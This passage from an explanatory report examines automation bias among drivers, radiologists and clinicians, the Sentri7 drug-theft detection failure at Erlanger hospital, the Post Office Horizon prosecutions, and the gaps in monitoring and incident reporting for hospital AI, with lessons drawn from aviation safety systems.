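People supervising an automated system can also fail to intervene when they are looking in the right direction. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable driver-assistance system on a test track. At the end of the drive, the car approached an obstacle that the system would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers had their eyes on the road and saw the obstacle, but hit it because they expected the car to deal with it.

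### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of these ratings wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggested rating was right | When it was wrong |
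|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. That group had only five members, and the suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Errors would be rarer in practice, which could make readers less watchful, according to the research on attention.

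People may fail to recognise bad advice from an AI even when it comes with an explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a model that was deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in every patient over 80, lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this harm, even when the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

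In a small trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors trained in the use of AI still did worse when its advice was wrong. All 44 had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. Those given sound advice on all six cases scored 85%, while those given wrong advice on three of the six scored 73%. The trial did not include untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

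### When a second look is independent

Suppose a hospital's software misjudges 10 of every 100 images. A radiologist who reads the images without seeing the software's output, and is right 80% of the time, will misjudge about two of those 10. If she sees the output first and is right in only 20% of the cases where it is wrong, like the least experienced group in the mammography study, she will misjudge about eight. The estimate of two assumes that the images the software misjudges are no harder for people than the rest, so the real benefit of a separate reading is probably smaller.

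A person who sees only the system's display provides even less protection. She can notice a missing or absurd value but, like the Royal Majesty's officers at their chart, has nothing to compare a plausible error with. To check the system independently, she needs information that did not pass through it, and she should record her own judgement before she sees the system's. This takes nearly as long as working without the system, so an organisation can usually do it only for a sample of cases.

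Organisations can also measure whether people are still paying attention. Airport security software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and records how many the screeners notice. A hospital could similarly insert some deliberately wrong reports among those its AI software produces. If readers noticed only 8 out of 20, the hospital would have reason to think they also miss many of the software's real errors. Staff would have to withdraw each false report before anyone used it to treat a patient.

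### Missing fentanyl at Erlanger

Software that raises no alarm can make managers believe there is nothing to find. CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, a 2026 article produced by KFF Health News, describes such a case at Erlanger Baroness, the largest hospital in Chattanooga. The hospital used Sentri7, AI software that monitors medication records for signs of theft.

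According to an order by the Tennessee Board of Nursing, a nurse anaesthetist admitted that in March 2025 he began taking fentanyl left over from operations. He used it once or twice a week at first and daily by June. On or around June 30, colleagues saw him slurring his words, swaying with his eyes closed and struggling to stay awake. He failed a drug test, and the hospital dismissed him.

The hospital then audited four months of his records. It found about five occasions when Sentri7 had not flagged missing drugs, and further mismatches between the drugs dispensed and the amounts recorded as discarded. According to the board's order, the software should have flagged these mismatches. In Bajaj's terms, this part of the failure was incidental, because the evidence was already in the records. The nurse's admission implies many more thefts than five. Some may have left no trace, because the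 records still balance if a nurse records leftover fentanyl as discarded but keeps it. Drowsiness was evidence that did not depend on those records.

Nobody has publicly established why the software raised no alert. According to the order, Sentri7 was in its "initial learning phase" at Erlanger. An executive at Wolters Kluwer, which makes Sentri7, did not discuss Erlanger but said the software has no such phase, because the company trains it on 9 to 12 months of a new hospital's past data. The company declined to answer questions about the case but said it remained confident in the software. The hospital declined to comment. One outside specialist suspected user error, since detecting thefts of this kind is among the software's most basic tasks. Another, a pharmacist at Johns Hopkins, said that in his experience such software works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record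 drugs differently.

Earlier evidence for the software had looked stronger than it was. In a 2022 study, the software searched two years of records from 10 hospitals and found all 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs. The study's lead author worked for the company that then owned the software. Politico reported that the software detected thefts an average of 160 days earlier than previous methods. Investigators had already caught all 22 by other means, so the study had the same selective labels problem and couldn't show how often the software would miss thieves who had escaped notice.

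Hospitals must report stolen drugs to the US Drug Enforcement Administration, but the reports are confidential and don't have to mention software. CBS News found no requirement to report a malfunction of such software to anyone. The Erlanger failure became public only because the state released a batch of disciplinary orders that included the nurse's.

A hospital in Glendale, California, had used a competing product, ControlCheck, since 2018. The software did flag an intensive-care nurse's unsafe handling of drugs, but the hospital's quality programme did not review or act on the data. In July 2025, staff found the nurse unconscious in a locker room with morphine and a used syringe while two patients were under the nurse's care. Inspectors found that the hospital had no written policy for using the software. The quality programme had left the investigation to a separate drug-theft team and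 was waiting for the result. A more sensitive detector might have helped at Erlanger, but in Glendale it would only have produced more unanswered warnings.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office had clear signs of errors in its Horizon accounting system but blamed the subpostmasters who ran its branches. Horizon, which Fujitsu built and the Post Office introduced in 1999, was conventional software with no learned component. It calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have, and the subpostmaster compared this with what was there.

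A gap between the two could mean that money was missing or that Horizon's figure was wrong. In 2015, for instance, Horizon recorded a single £8,000 transfer of cash to a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, four times, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. The Post Office generally blamed subpostmasters for gaps and demanded repayment. Many subpostmasters later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having trouble. Each could see only one branch, so they could not recognise a pattern that pointed to the software.

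Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office brought roughly 700 of the prosecutions. A High Court judge ruled in December 2019 that earlier versions of Horizon had not been remotely robust and that faults could cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned most of the rest.

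The rules of evidence made it harder to challenge Horizon. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, considered this requirement burdensome, and Parliament repealed it. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's known faults. Subpostmasters on trial had little chance of getting those records unless they could already raise a doubt about the system, which was hard to do without them.

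In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first have to disclose known faults, security weaknesses and changes to the system. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025 on reforming the legal presumption that computers work correctly. Defenders of such a presumption point out that courts handle huge numbers of routine computer records, such as phone logs and breath-test results, and could not examine the software behind each one. Disclosing existing fault logs would cost much less than proving that every computer works, but it would not reveal unrecorded faults.

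### Who monitors a hospital's models

In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) asked 21 specialists about who looks after hospital AI once it is in use. Nearly all knew that models deteriorate, and most could describe a failure, but people had almost always discovered these failures by chance. One computer scientist recalled a hospital laboratory system that gave wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

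The interviews describe how the monitoring of deployed models can fall between professions. A machine-learning researcher said that monitoring was not their role, and that hospital IT departments were too busy with old software. Clinicians see individual patients, so a nurse may notice that a tool has failed a certain kind of patient without learning that colleagues have seen the same thing. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor as the final check to playing with only a goalkeeper. Skilled engineers often leave for better-paid jobs and take their knowledge of the model with them.

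Owens and colleagues also argue that institutions can benefit from not knowing about harms, which they call *strategic ignorance*. In their account, courts do not always hold institutions liable for harms they say they were unaware of. The interviews support this claim less directly than the one about confusion over roles. Interviewees described a fear of falling behind in adopting AI, but the link to liability comes mainly from earlier research. The sample was small and drew partly on personal contacts, so the study shows how monitoring can fail but not how many hospitals have the problem.

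Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) state in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* that only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after introducing it in 2024, and that most of those lacked continuous detection of drift. The percentage comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, in which Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) analysed a voluntary national survey by the American Hospital Association. Their findings on evaluation do not mention drift detection, so the claim about drift has no visible support there.

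Huang and colleagues' 58.1% figure appears to be a share of the hospitals that used predictive models, not of all hospitals. The survey asked what proportion of a hospital's models had gone through each kind of evaluation. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, which uses the same questions, counts a hospital as monitoring if it monitored most or all of its predictive AI. If Huang and colleagues did the same, the 58.1% would include a hospital that monitored six of its ten models but not one that monitored four.

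The survey relies on hospitals' own reports, usually from their chief information officers. Hospitals that did not respond tended to be smaller and more rural. Huang and colleagues gave more weight to similar hospitals that did respond, but this cannot correct for differences the survey did not record. The question about monitoring also does not establish how often hospitals did it. One institution began by checking its models once a year, its chief medical informatics officer told Owens and colleagues. A hospital that does this could truthfully report that it monitors its models, but a fault can stay hidden for months between yearly checks.

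Some hospitals may not know whom to ask about a faulty model. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their predictive models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, though such a large jump may partly reflect who answered the survey. The number of systems to monitor is also growing. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Those that reported specific uses averaged more than nine of the 16 listed in the survey.

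One person whom Owens and colleagues interviewed suggested copying the rules for hospital laboratories. Each US laboratory must check that a test works locally, even after a regulator has approved it. The laboratory must also appoint a director who is responsible for this, and inspectors visit. The same arrangement for AI would give the nurse with a puzzling case someone to tell, although it would not make a model more accurate.

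### What organisations must report

Reporting rules can connect cases that look isolated to the people who see them. The main rules for vehicles, medical devices and high-risk AI cover different events:

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order on crashes | Makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Specified crashes in which the system was in use within 30 seconds of impact | Five days after learning of the most serious crashes |
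| US medical device reporting | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them if repeated | Usually 30 days after becoming aware |
| US medical device reporting | Hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused | 10 working days after becoming aware |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | Usually 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death |

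NHTSA first issued the crash-reporting order in 2021 and relaxed some of its requirements in 2025. A crash is easy to notice, but the company can report it only after learning that it happened and that the software was in use. Tesla admitted that gaps in its data had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, which shows how reports can go missing even when the duty to report is clear.

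The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some hospital AI as medical devices. By the end of 2025 it had authorised more than 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to Conteh and colleagues. It concentrates on reviewing products before sale, and manufacturers can also ask it to approve specified future changes to a model in advance, along with the tests that each change must pass. The FDA does not regulate many of the prediction tools in hospital record systems. Even for regulated devices, hospitals do not have to report a malfunction that has not caused serious harm. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use.

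The EU AI Act goes further by requiring companies to look for problems. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, but leaves most incidents involving medical devices to the existing rules on device safety. Neither article has much practical effect yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the high-risk duties now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

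Most of these deadlines begin when someone becomes aware of an event, so a concealed failure may never trigger them. If a model wrongly rates a patient as low-risk and she later dies of the disease, her doctors may have no reason to suspect the software, and neither the hospital nor the manufacturer will have anything to report. Article 72 could close part of this gap, but only if the provider collects outcomes that the model's own decisions have not removed from the records.

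### What aviation does differently

In aviation, the people who learn from accidents are separate from those who may be to blame for them. The NTSB, which investigated the Royal Majesty, is independent of the transport industry and its regulators. It determines probable causes and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil lawsuits for damages.

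Pilots, controllers and mechanics can also report errors that caused no accident. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976, and it removes names before sharing information from the reports. Someone who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. In return, the regulator receives information that people would otherwise have had good reason to hide.

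Hospital AI would be harder to investigate in this way. A plane crash is obvious, and it leaves wreckage and flight recorders. Hospital patients are already ill, and a legal scholar interviewed by Owens and colleagues pointed out that it is difficult to tell whether a decision or the disease caused a bad outcome. An independent investigator would be most useful once audits or outcome monitoring had identified cases to examine. Confidential reports could help find those cases, especially when staff notice something odd that has not yet harmed anyone.

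### Objections on cost, false alarms and liability

Monitoring takes experts away from other work, and small hospitals have few to spare. A legal expert whom Owens and colleagues interviewed described strong local governance as desirable but very expensive. If every hospital had to build its own monitoring programme, some might give up useful software. Hospitals that use the same product could share the work, and the product's maker could combine their results. They would still need some local checks, because a model may fail only with one hospital's patients or equipment.

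More monitoring also means more false alarms, and people who receive too many stop responding. Broad reporting duties can overwhelm a regulator in the same way. A hospital can limit the load on staff by using monitoring scores to choose cases for routine review and keeping urgent alarms for errors that could soon cause serious harm. Regulators can require prompt reports of serious incidents and collect reports of minor ones through a confidential channel. Glendale shows why someone must also have a duty to answer the remaining alarms.

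Lawyers may advise against looking for faults because the results could become evidence in court. Erlanger prepared a written statement about its software but never released it, and a spokesperson said that the legal team was debating whether to discuss the matter. Since 2005, US law has let hospitals send analyses of safety problems to approved *patient safety organisations* under a legal privilege that generally keeps the analyses out of lawsuits. The privilege does not cover the underlying medical records, which an injured patient can still use.

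Such protection disadvantages patients, who may never learn that a hospital had studied the fault that injured them. It also leaves hospitals with a reason not to look for faults, because a hospital that never looks has no findings to protect. A legal duty to monitor would make failing to look a violation in itself. Combining that duty with confidential reporting of minor errors would give hospitals less reason to avoid looking and staff less reason to stay silent.
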